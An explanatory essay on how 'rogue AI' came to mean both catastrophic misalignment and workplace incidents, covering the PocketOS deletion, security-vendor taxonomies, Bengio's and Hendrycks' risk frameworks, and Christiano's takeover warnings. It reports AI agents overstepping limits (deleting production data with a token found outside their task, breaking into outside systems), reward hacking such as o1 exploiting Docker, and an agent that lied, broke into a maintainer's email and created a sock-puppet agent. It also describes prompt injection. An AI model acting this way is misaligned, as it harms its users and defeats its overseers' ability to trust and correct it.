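# How "rogue AI" came to mean both an alignment failure and a company security incident

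## What people call rogue AI, and older uses of the word

"Rogue AI" means an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the limits its makers or users meant to set, or against their interests. AI safety researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have used the term for an autonomous system that could endanger humanity. Since 2024, security companies, journalists and some safety advocates have also used it for much smaller events inside companies, such as a chatbot leaking salaries or a coding tool deleting files. Many of these events involve an AI agent, which is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can log in to a database and change it, rather than just answer a question about it as a chatbot would.

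On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that proves a request has permission, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also worked for everything else. Nine seconds after the agent sent a single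 command, the volume was gone, along with the live customer data and the backups stored on it.

IBTimes UK used "rogue" in its headline, *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, wrote of "the rogue AI agent" in the same sentence that reported Railway's apparent admission of some blame. Other accounts did not use the word. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, called Cursor the "digital culprit". The machine-written summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), described the deletion as a mistake the agent made after misinterpreting its task. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, attributed the damage to human design choices, chiefly access that was too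 broad and backups that the same deletion could reach.

### Four causes

Security companies apply the word to causes that have little in common. Netwrix's *Rogue AI*, a 2026 glossary entry from a seller of monitoring software, covers tampering by an attacker, wrong settings, excess permissions, and a model that finds an unapproved route to its goal. Trend Micro, a maker of security software, also includes AI that criminals build for themselves. Four causes are worth keeping apart:

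- Misalignment: an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend, with no attacker involved. Example: an agent meets a login error during routine work and deletes a storage volume to get rid of it.
- Compromised agent: an attacker has changed the agent's behaviour. Example: a line of hidden text in an email gets an assistant to forward its user's inbox to a stranger.
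- Misconfigured deployment: the people who installed the agent gave it wrong permissions, settings or information. Example: a company's internal help chatbot, asked about career development, replies with other people's salaries.
- Malicious use: a person deliberately uses or builds an AI system to do harm. Example: a criminal disguises a small language model as a system update, and it searches the victim's emails and documents for anything valuable.

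The last two examples are Trend Micro's, and the company calls both systems rogue.

Misalignment includes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests. Netwrix lists a much larger case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models under evaluation escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Netwrix says the models were trying to get the answers to a benchmark.

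Attackers can compromise an agent through what it reads. The email example above is a prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its user had given them. Attackers can also compromise a model earlier, through its training data. Trend Micro describes Russian groups seeding the web with false news stories, which developers then collect as training data and their models repeat as fact. *Can Rogue AI Become a Threat to Cybersecurity?* (Mir, 2024) describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay in similar terms. Twitter users taught Tay to be racist within hours of its release, and Microsoft shut it down, in Mir's words, "realizing it had gone rogue", although Tay was not defying the people who were talking to it.

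It is stranger to call the criminal's disguised language model rogue, because it does exactly what its builder wants. Trend Micro can include it because the company's definition covers AI that acts against the interests of "humanity in general" as well as those of its creators and users. Under that definition, an AI counts as rogue because of whom it harms, whether or not it obeys its builder.

The causes also combine. At PocketOS, the agent used means that nobody had intended, but it could do so only because a file contained a token with far too much access. Another of Netwrix's examples also had two causes. In July 2026, Anthropic was running internal cybersecurity tests in environments that its staff believed were isolated. A misconfiguration had left them connected to the live internet, and three Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Proper isolation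 would have prevented this, and the open connection would have been mostly harmless if the models had stopped when they reached someone else's servers. Singling out one cause is not very useful because both problems need fixing, and a report that says only that the models went rogue leaves out the misconfiguration.

Security staff record this kind of reasoning in a threat model, a structured account of what could cause harm, by what route, and which defences apply. An entry for PocketOS might list a coding agent as the source of harm, a stored token as the route, and restricting that token to changing web domains only as the defence. An entry for a compromised agent would be different, and Trend Micro recommends different protections for each of its types of rogue AI.

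Safety researchers and governments often use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is a possible result of any of the four causes. The AI researcher David Krueger, writing in Fortune (2026), gives a small and temporary example in which a safety director at Meta watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk despite her repeated commands to stop. The PocketOS deletion fits the term less well because it was over before anyone could have tried to stop it, and the agent answered Crane's questions afterwards.

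### Cause, authorisation and severity

When people say an agent "went rogue", they may be describing who or what caused the action, whether anyone had authorised it, or how bad the result was. These can vary independently, and the PocketOS case is documented well enough to consider each separately.

Most news coverage of the cause relied on the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it produced a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing". The explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that studies have found agents producing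 sycophantic answers to appease a user. An angry customer who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology whether or not it describes what happened inside the model.

The two companies largely agree about what the token could do. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that it had access to the whole account, the most that Railway offers. The companies disagree about whose fault that was. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that every one was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make it obvious which to pick. A good part of the explanation lies outside the model in either case, since no customer could have configured the deployment safely if Crane is right, and doing so would have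 taken some luck or expertise if Abdelwahab is.

Whether the deletion was authorised depends on the sense of the word. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database says that the agent deleted everything "in a single unauthorized API call". Abdelwahab writes that the same call "was authenticated" and that Railway's systems honoured it as they would any other. The token was genuine and carried the power to delete volumes, so the software treated the request as permitted. But no person had asked for a deletion, as Abdelwahab also says, so in the everyday sense it was unauthorised. There was also a written rule, though a less exact one than the coverage implied. The instruction that the agent quoted back to Crane forbade destructive *git* commands, which are commands to a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a storage volume through a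 hosting company's interface is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, although any sensible employee would have seen that it applied with even greater force to a whole database.

The same ambiguity appears in two articles about what seems to be a single later incident, the deletion of a Swedish television season before its premiere. The page title of TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* uses the phrase "Rogue AI agent", which directs attention to the software. The word "unsupervised" in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* directs attention instead to the people who should have been watching it. That article adds that somebody had given the agent access to the production server.

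On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, Crane believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. People were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By the Monday, Farrant reports, Crane had confirmed that the lost data was back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The harm turned out to be an outage of more than thirty hours and a miserable weekend rather than three months of missing records, although the cause and the authorisation were the same. If an agent had sent the identical command at a company with a worse host, it could have put that company out of business.

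Writers also disagree on how much harm the word implies. Krueger's article cites the deleted emails and two other incidents as signs that "rogue AI is no longer hypothetical". In one of those two, an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and in the other, an agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The article is concerned with AIs turning against humans. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* uses the word for the loss of some teaching notes. "Rogue" has a history of meaning both "rebellious" and "doing something nobody approved", and "accidentally" comes close to contradicting it only in the first sense.

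### Machines that turn on their makers

The evidence for that history consists of dated documents, which can show what a writer meant by "rogue" in a particular year but not how common the phrase was. An older example may always turn up. Counts of incidents do not measure how common the phrase was either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, for example, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, regardless of whether anyone called them rogue.

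The phrase "rogue AI" is unlikely to be much older than the term "AI", which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates to 1973 in the sense of a sentient computer. The dictionary's entry for *artificial intelligence* as a thinking machine starts in 1969, with Frank Herbert's *Dune Messiah*, and the editors are still asking for earlier examples. The 1973 quotation for "AI", from a story by Gardner Dozois, already has an AI linking itself into a network of powerful computers while the humans scurry about in confusion. A 1995 guide to the television series *The X-Files* describes a "learning machine" that apparently killed a man to preserve itself. By 2006 Brian Stableford was writing of "renegade artificial intelligences", the same idea as "rogue AI".

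Writers were calling AI programs "rogue" by the mid-1990s. A review in Kirkus Reviews (1996), dated 1 September, uses the word for a dangerous AI program created by the heroine of a David Ambrose thriller, and questions whether she can build a second program to "fight, tame, and humanize her rogue". Gregory Rawlins's *Moths to the Flame*, a book about computing from the same period, includes a short piece of fiction that mentions "rogue intelligences" and "smart rogue programs". Neither text contains the exact phrase "rogue AI", so its first use remains unknown.

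In Rawlins's story, programmers of the 2020s have put "fetters" on their software, which has grown too complicated for them to understand. One of them, lonely on her fortieth birthday, removes the shackles from her most advanced program, so it goes free without rebelling. Fifteen years later she suspects that it has invented false identities, perhaps formed a company, and could be imitating any legitimate program on her own machines without her noticing. The story uses the language of slavery and escape, which was familiar in the genre. The dictionary quotes a 1977 review by George Zebrowski in which programming a conscious machine is slavery and destroying one is murder. A rogue in this setting is a servant that no longer has a master, and Rawlins leaves open whether it means any harm.

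The best-known fictional machines are clearer examples. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills members of its crew. Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war against the people who built it. Computer users knew both names well before they had AI agents to worry about. In April 1993, Dare, who had already named two machines "hal" and "skynet", wrote to an online discussion group from a NASA address to ask for more villainous computers from science fiction (*Need infamous computer names*, 1993).

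Trend Micro also uses HAL and Skynet as familiar examples of rogue AI, and it classes them as *accidental* rogues, a category it otherwise uses for design flaws and bugs. This is defensible for HAL. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, the computer breaks down because it was ordered to conceal the purpose of the mission from the crew, which is closer to a misconfigured deployment than to a mutiny. But few people remember HAL that way. The films left a picture of a machine that acquires a purpose of its own and pursues it against its makers, and journalists still draw on that picture when they report ordinary failures. For example, the web address of the PocketOS report in Cape Argus (2026), a South African newspaper, includes the words "the machines are rising".

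### Things and people without permission

Computer security had a separate use for the word. A rogue access point is a wireless router that someone has connected to an organisation's network without the administrators' approval. It may have been installed by an intruder, or by an employee who wanted a better signal. The router is called rogue because it is unapproved, although it works as its manufacturer intended and nobody thinks it has goals of its own.

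A rogue antivirus program is a fake that imitates a virus scanner, reports infections that do not exist, and asks for money to remove them. Here "rogue" means fraudulent, and permission is less simple than with the router, since the victim has often agreed to install the program after being deceived about what it was. A rogue employee is a person with a genuine password who uses it for something the employer has not approved. This use does involve motive, and it is the closest match to an AI agent, which also holds valid credentials and can exceed its instructions while using them. After the PocketOS deletion, IANS advised companies to treat agents as "privileged identities", extending a practice that security teams had developed for powerful human accounts.

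In this tradition, "rogue" means unauthorized, and when applied to routers and programs it implies nothing about intentions. Futurism uses the word in this sense when it reports that "a rogue AI agent" caused a security incident at Meta by giving advice it "wasn't authorized to share". Netwrix goes further and denies that rogue AI is a new category of risk. In its glossary, the company describes it as the same problem of guarding configuration files that organisations have dealt with for decades. Netwrix sells software for monitoring configuration files, so this conclusion suits its business. At least one of the entry's own examples does not support the conclusion, because an altered file does not explain why a model under test would break into another company to look for benchmark answers.

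Abdelwahab's post for Railway uses the phrase in both senses. It opens by comparing the PocketOS deletion to a television comedy in which "the AI goes rogue" and deletes all the code, which refers to the idea of a machine that turns on its makers. It later recommends a newer way of connecting agents to Railway that gives them only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Here, going rogue means stepping outside a list of permitted operations, so the claim is true almost by definition. It would not reassure anybody who had the first meaning in mind, since an agent can do plenty of damage with tools it is allowed to use. For example, Netwrix's use of "rogue AI" covers an agent that combines individually approved permissions into a capability that nobody had reviewed.

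## 2023 and 2024: safety researchers define rogue AI as a threat to humanity

On 23 May 2023, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, published a formal definition of rogue AI in the blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Bengio (2023) called an AI "potentially rogue" if it is autonomous and could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". Autonomous here means that the system acts in the world without a person checking whether each action is acceptable.

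The definition requires autonomy and the potential for harm on a large enough scale, regardless of the cause. A system counts as potentially rogue because of what it could do, even if it has not yet disobeyed anyone or done anything. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was autonomous in roughly this sense, but losing one company's records falls far short of a catastrophe for a large fraction of humanity.

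### Two hypotheses and three claims

AI scientists disagreed sharply in 2023 about whether people could lose control of powerful AI, and it was unclear how such a catastrophe would actually happen. Bengio tried to make the discussion more concrete by setting out an argument in steps:

- Hypothesis 1: human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines.
- Hypothesis 2: a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have other advantages.
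- Claim 1: if both hypotheses are true, people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans across the board) that acts autonomously to achieve goals.
- Claim 2: such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity.
- Claim 3: people could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew how to build superintelligence.

Bengio reports a general scientific consensus on the first hypothesis. Rejecting it means believing that human intelligence has some supernatural ingredient, or depends on what the brain is made of as well as on the computations it performs. The second hypothesis rests on things that computers can already do. An AI can run copies of itself on many machines and pool what they learn, and it can read the whole internet fairly quickly. It can also use far more power than a brain, with a cluster of 10,000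 chips drawing about a million watts and a brain about 12. Bengio grants that evolution gave brains some learning tricks that AI systems still lacked.

For the first claim, Bengio argues that researchers already train goal-directed systems through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving a goal. A superintelligent version would need better learning but no new kind of motivation. It would be autonomous even if a person had chosen its main goal, because it would have to work out its own subgoals. Bengio also expects people to set goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give such a system a harmful one.

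Most of the disagreement is about the second claim. In Bengio's example, somebody asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the human population. It does this because people are the main obstacle to the goal and the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. Bengio accepts that harm might not follow and that researchers may learn to align such systems well enough. But he says that nobody has yet done so, and that a slight mismatch between an AI's goals and ours matters much more when the AI is far more powerful than we are.

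That is a reasonable answer, but it shows how wide the definition is. Every autonomous superintelligence is potentially rogue until someone can guarantee that it won't harm humanity, even if it never hurts anybody. The third claim is similarly modest, since Bengio agrees that people won't necessarily build a rogue AI just because they can.

In May 2023 the danger was also still distant. Bengio wrote that language models had "little or no agency", although a program called Auto-GPT had shown that people could turn them into goal-driven systems. That soon changed, and by the time of the PocketOS deletion, coding agents were ordinary commercial products.

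### Rogue on purpose or by accident

Bengio describes several routes by which a potentially rogue AI could appear. Somebody intends the harm in only one of them.

| Route | Does anyone intend the harm? | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Genocidal humans | Yes | A person with the necessary skills and hardware builds an AI and gives it the goal of destroying humanity or part of it. |
| Instrumental goals | No | The AI harms people as a step towards some other goal, for example by turning most of the planet into computing hardware. |
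| Wireheading | No | The AI finds a way to cheat and maximise its own reward, and then does anything to keep the reward coming. |
| Human-like design | No | Researchers who want to create human-like beings give an AI a survival instinct. |
| Evolutionary pressure | No | Competing developers keep and copy the most powerful systems, which are likely to be the more autonomous ones. |

Bengio starts with the intentional route, malicious use in which the AI does what its builder asks, because it is the fastest and the simplest to understand. A few angry or unstable people normally lack the means to threaten all of humanity. Even a nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise, and it destroys only one city or region. A publicly available recipe for a rogue AI would remove that limit. Safeguards built into the AI might not help much, because users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions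 within months of its release.

Bengio's recommendations follow the same division. Some deal with the AI itself, such as more alignment research and a ban on giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of the time. Others are meant to reduce the number of people who would want to build a rogue AI, and include mental health care for everyone on Earth, better education and much less inequality.

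A few months later, Bengio (2023) used "rogue AIs" in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, to mean powerful systems that try to carry out harmful goals "irrespective of whether the outcomes are intended by humans". Bengio divides harm from AI into three categories. People may deliberately use AI as a destructive tool, cause harm with it by mistake (for example, with a system that discriminates against women), or lose control of it. Bengio adds that the loss of control can be intentional, and says that the discussion of rogue AIs mainly concerns deliberate destructive use and loss of control.

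Bengio's broad use of "misalignment" can obscure the fact that his "rogue AI" includes AI that does what its developers and users intend. His article treats even a criminal's obedient AI as an example of misalignment, because the criminal's aims conflict with society's. In the narrower sense, where an AI departs from what its developers and users intended, that AI is not misaligned. Safety researchers were therefore already using "rogue AI" for more than alignment failures before security companies applied it to criminals' AI. When Trend Micro included AI that criminals build for themselves, it was applying Bengio's first route to much smaller harms.

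### Would other AIs stop it?

The main objection to Bengio's argument came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a comment on a summary of his post by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The reader argued that by the time anyone could build a superhuman rogue AI, other people would probably have superhuman or nearly superhuman AIs of their own, which the rogue AI would also have to defeat. The reader said this was the most common objection among sceptics who accepted that human-level AI was possible.

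The same reader suggested ways to repair the argument. Destroying the world may be easier than protecting it. For example, if destroying it took AIs with a collective IQ of 200 and preventing this took an IQ of 300, the attackers would have a long head start. Or alignment may be so difficult that nobody can build a trustworthy defensive AI. Another commenter thought AI might improve so quickly that a rogue system would arrive in a world much like that of 2023, before any such defences existed. This commenter also doubted that defensive AIs could keep up, since they would have to be safe and a rogue AI would not.

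The objection is a valid criticism of the post. The post's three claims lead only to the existence of a potentially rogue AI, and no step shows that it would win. The objection also raises a problem for the definition. The harm an AI could do to a large fraction of humanity depends on the defenses against it, so the same system might be potentially rogue in a badly defended world but fairly harmless in a well-defended one.

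In the *Journal of Democracy* article, Bengio proposes a defence called "Plan B". He argues that regulation will never be foolproof, so independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies should develop AIs that can defend against rogue ones, and keep their methods secret. If one laboratory accidentally produced a rogue AI, the others would have good AIs at least as capable to counter it. However, Bengio concedes that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, and that the defenders might go rogue themselves. Whether this plan is reassuring therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is.

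### One risk among four

In June 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, three researchers at the Center for AI Safety, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which sorts the dangers by cause: malicious use (intentional), competition between companies or countries, or the "AI race" (structural), accidents in the organisations that develop AI (accidental), and rogue AIs (internal). They describe rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests" and regard them as the only one of the four dangers that is unique to AI. They discuss four mechanisms under this heading.

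The first is proxy gaming, which is much the same as reward hacking. It arises because developers often cannot measure what they want, so they train a system on a measurable substitute. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. It found a place where it could hit the same three targets over and over, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. In a more serious example, a healthcare program used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Less money had been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the program identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have picked for extra care.

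Goal drift means that an AI's goals change over time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the way people first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake. If some condition repeatedly helped an AI earn rewards, the AI might begin to seek that condition for its own sake. Goals could also drift in groups of AIs as they imitate or compete with one another.

An AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal. The paper gives computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The paper also cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to build shelters out of loose objects, although the researchers had rewarded them only for staying hidden.

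The last mechanism is deception. In one experiment, researchers used a camera to judge whether a robot arm had grasped a ball, and the system learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The paper warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a much more capable system behaves well during testing and pursues its own goals afterward, much as Volkswagen's cars produced low emissions only under laboratory conditions.

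The evidence for these mechanisms was uneven in 2023. Proxy gaming had already caused real harm. The case for goal drift relied mostly on an analogy with people and societies, and the paper describes that section as its most speculative. There were examples of deception and power-seeking from games and laboratories, but a robot hand in front of a camera is very different from an AI that hides its plans from the company that built it.

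The categories also overlap. In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues write that "malicious actors could intentionally create rogue AIs". Their example is ChaosGPT, an agent built on GPT-4 and told to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan far enough ahead to be dangerous. The chapter on rogue AIs opens with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which is a better example of Twitter users tampering with a system than of a system developing its own goals. So although Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause, they use "rogue AI" both for one of those causes and for a dangerous system, whoever made it dangerous.

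Elsewhere the researchers say AI companies should prepare for two kinds of emergency, security incidents such as cyberattacks and safety incidents in which AIs behave "in an unintended and destructive manner". The PocketOS deletion would be a safety incident under that description. But the advice appears in the chapter on organisational accidents, and the researchers do not suggest that every safety incident involves a rogue AI.

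### The Air Force drone

In the same weeks, many journalists were less careful and reported that a US Air Force drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulation, although no such simulation had been run.

The story of a drone turning on its operator came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. According to the society's summary, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final approval. The drone earned points for destroying the sites. When the operator refused permission, it killed the operator, because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective".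 The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society, adding that nobody had to run it to see that a drone might plausibly behave this way. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place, and said that Hamilton's comments appeared to have been taken out of context. The claim about context is less convincing than Hamilton's own explanation, because the summary quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation", and it is hard to imagine a context that would make those words hypothetical. The War Zone wondered whether Air Force headquarters would know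 about a small test at one base. But Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing, also denied that the test took place, so there is little reason to think it did.

Hamilton does not use the word "rogue" in the passages quoted by The War Zone, but headlines did. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* also borrowed the name of the machine in the *Terminator* films. Vice revised its story several times. It first put quotation marks around "kills" and explained that no actual person had died, then changed the headline and text after the denials. The web address still contains the phrases "goes rogue" and "kills human operator". The society's correction puts the phrase "rogue AI drone simulation" in quotation marks. C4ISRNET (2023), a military technology site, called the affair the "killer-drone-gone-rogue episode" when it reported the Air Force's denial. The newspaper Dawn used "rogue AI drone experiment"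 in its headline while relaying a BBC story, *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, that does not use the word "rogue".

People were still sharing the story after Hamilton had withdrawn it, according to Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023). Tuquero (2023) rated false an Instagram video's claim that the drone "had a mind of its own" in a fact check for PolitiFact, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*.

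As a thought experiment, it illustrates well what Hendrycks and colleagues were describing. The points are a proxy for what the Air Force wants, the drone exploits them, and penalising one loophole leads it to another. It is much less convincing as an account of how engineers would build a weapon. The War Zone asked why they would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that aircraft designers always include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" if the first behaves strangely.

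The imagined harm is also far too small for Bengio's definition, since the drone kills one person. C4ISRNET nevertheless linked the story to a recent open letter warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Vice compared the drone to a hypothetical AI that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. But its article also described two other cases as "instances of AI going rogue", one in which a lawyer filed invented court cases written by ChatGPT and one in which a man killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. Neither chatbot was autonomous in Bengio's sense, and the lawyer's mistake was not checking his references. Within ten days of Bengio's post, at least one news site was already using "going rogue" for almost anything harmful that an AI might do.

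### The catastrophic sense in 2025 and 2026

Safety researchers kept the original idea after other people began to use the phrase more loosely. In the 2023 post, Bengio had written that the safest kind of AI would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with colleagues, builds on this idea and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would help researchers without pursuing goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail against AI agents that other people build anyway. The paper's abstract still warns of agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves against human interests, but it does not use the word "rogue".

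Bengio was still using the word that December. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) named three categories of catastrophic risk: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and "the loss of control to rogue AIs". This list resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' more than the 2023 post, because it separates people who use AI to do harm from rogue AI.

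Paul Christiano gave the clearest recent warning in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, though he spoke of an AI "takeover" rather than "rogue AI". Christiano is a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and helped to develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His estimate for the nearer term is reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Like Bengio's definition,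 his concerns the outcome and does not specify whether anybody intended it.

Much of the detail in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) is also familiar from 2023. The article reports Christiano's view that an AI resisting human control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. Hendrycks and colleagues had described rogue AIs doing the same with factions and states. Christiano also told the audience that AI systems can already recognise when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour, an ability that a treacherous turn would require.

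Field calls the possible catastrophe a "takeover" and uses "the rogue AI" for something smaller, an agent that deceived a software maintainer. Christiano had described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the person who maintained the software got in its way, the agent lied about what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request.

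## 2024 and 2025: security companies make rogue AI a business risk

In August 2024 Trend Micro began a series of blog posts about rogue AI for companies' cybersecurity staff. The first post starts with a comparison it credits to Bengio, that AI is like a bear people no longer control once they have taught it to escape from its cage. Trend Micro's definition of rogue AI still mentions humanity, alongside an AI's creators and users. Unlike Bengio's, it does not require the harm to be catastrophic, and the AI does not have to be autonomous.

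Containment also became something a business could put in place. Trend Micro recommends encryption, login checks, monitoring and limits on how much computing power an AI can use. These measures would help against a chatbot that leaks salaries, but the company does not explain how they would contain the kind of system Bengio was worried about, one smarter than the people trying to contain it.

The series ran until 17 October 2024. It shows what a large security company meant by "rogue AI", but it is poor evidence of how often such incidents had occurred. In September Trend Micro wrote that there were "demonstrated examples" of AI that attackers build for themselves, and described two kinds without naming a victim. On 3 October it wrote that there had been "no example to date" of attackers installing malicious AI in a target's systems.

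### Malicious, subverted and accidental

Trend Micro sorts rogue AI into three types, according to what people intended:

- Malicious: an attacker uses an AI of their own to do harm. This is malicious use.
- Subverted: an attacker takes over an AI that somebody else runs. This is a compromised agent. For example, a dishonest employee rewrites the standing instructions that a company's chatbot receives with every question, so that it ignores its safety rules.
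- Accidental: the AI does harm that nobody intended. This covers both misconfigured deployments and misalignment.

The match with the four causes is not perfect. One of Trend Micro's malicious examples is a fake privacy app called TrojanVPN, which searches a victim's computer for accounts with AI services and reports them to the criminals who run the app. They can then sell access to other criminals, who use it to write phishing emails. The company classifies this as malicious rogue AI, which it defines as an AI service of the attacker's "own design". But the criminals have only stolen an account. They did not design or change the AI, which works as it would for any customer.

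The accidental type covers the widest range of cases, from the salary chatbot's embarrassing answer to Skynet's nuclear war. It also includes HAL 9000 and an agent that splits its task into smaller ones and hands each to a new copy of itself. If every copy gets the same authority and computing budget as the original, the copies can multiply until they use up all available resources.

Trend Micro was inconsistent about what counts as an accidental rogue. In August, it gave hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, as an example of what an accidental rogue might produce. Its September post excludes ordinary hallucinations because they are always possible with this kind of AI. That limit is sensible, since otherwise every chatbot would count as rogue. It is harder to apply to agents, which can act on hallucinations as well as repeat them.

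### Too much access, in three versions

The last post in the series, Trend Micro's *How to Mitigate the Impact of Rogue AI Risks* (2024), connects the three types to a weakness that security teams already knew as "excessive agency". An AI system has excessive agency if it can use more functions than it needs, has too many permissions, or can do too much without a person's approval. The post sets out how each of these comes about for each type of rogue:

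| Weakness | Accidental | Subverted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | Staff set up the AI's abilities or safeguards wrongly. | An attacker adds or changes abilities, or gets around the safeguards. | The AI has the abilities that the attacker's plan requires. |
| Too many permissions | Staff set up its access wrongly. | An attacker increases its access. | The AI starts with no access and has to obtain all of it. |
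| Too much autonomy | Staff fail to specify which tasks need human review. | An attacker removes the person who reviews its work. | The defenders never had control of it. |

As an example for the permissions row, suppose a company's assistant reads suppliers' invoices, and then some program starts reading the payroll files.

If this is an accidental rogue, an administrator gave the assistant access to the whole finance system because that was quicker than choosing folders. The access was too broad from the first day, and anyone who checked the settings could have seen that. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires.

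If the assistant is a subverted rogue, its settings may have been correct when it read an invoice containing an attacker's hidden instructions, followed them, and obtained a login with more access. Checking the settings the day before would have revealed nothing, so the company also needs to screen what the assistant reads and question any sudden increase in its access.

A malicious rogue is a different program. It arrived on an accountant's laptop with no permissions and stole a password. The company never installed the program, so it has no settings to correct and has to look for the theft as it would with any other malware.

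The alarm could look much the same in all three cases, so the table helps someone responding to an alarm by listing three explanations to check.

### Where misaligned goals end up

Every entry in the table's accidental column is a configuration mistake. No entry covers an AI that has suitable permissions but pursues its task in a way nobody wanted.

Trend Micro had already described such a case in September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. OpenAI had tested o1 on a security exercise that required it to break into a program and find hidden text, but the program would not start. The model found that it could access Docker, the software that ran the test programs, and briefly tried to fix the fault. It then started a new copy of the program with a command to print the hidden text, and read the text in the log. OpenAI called this reward hacking.

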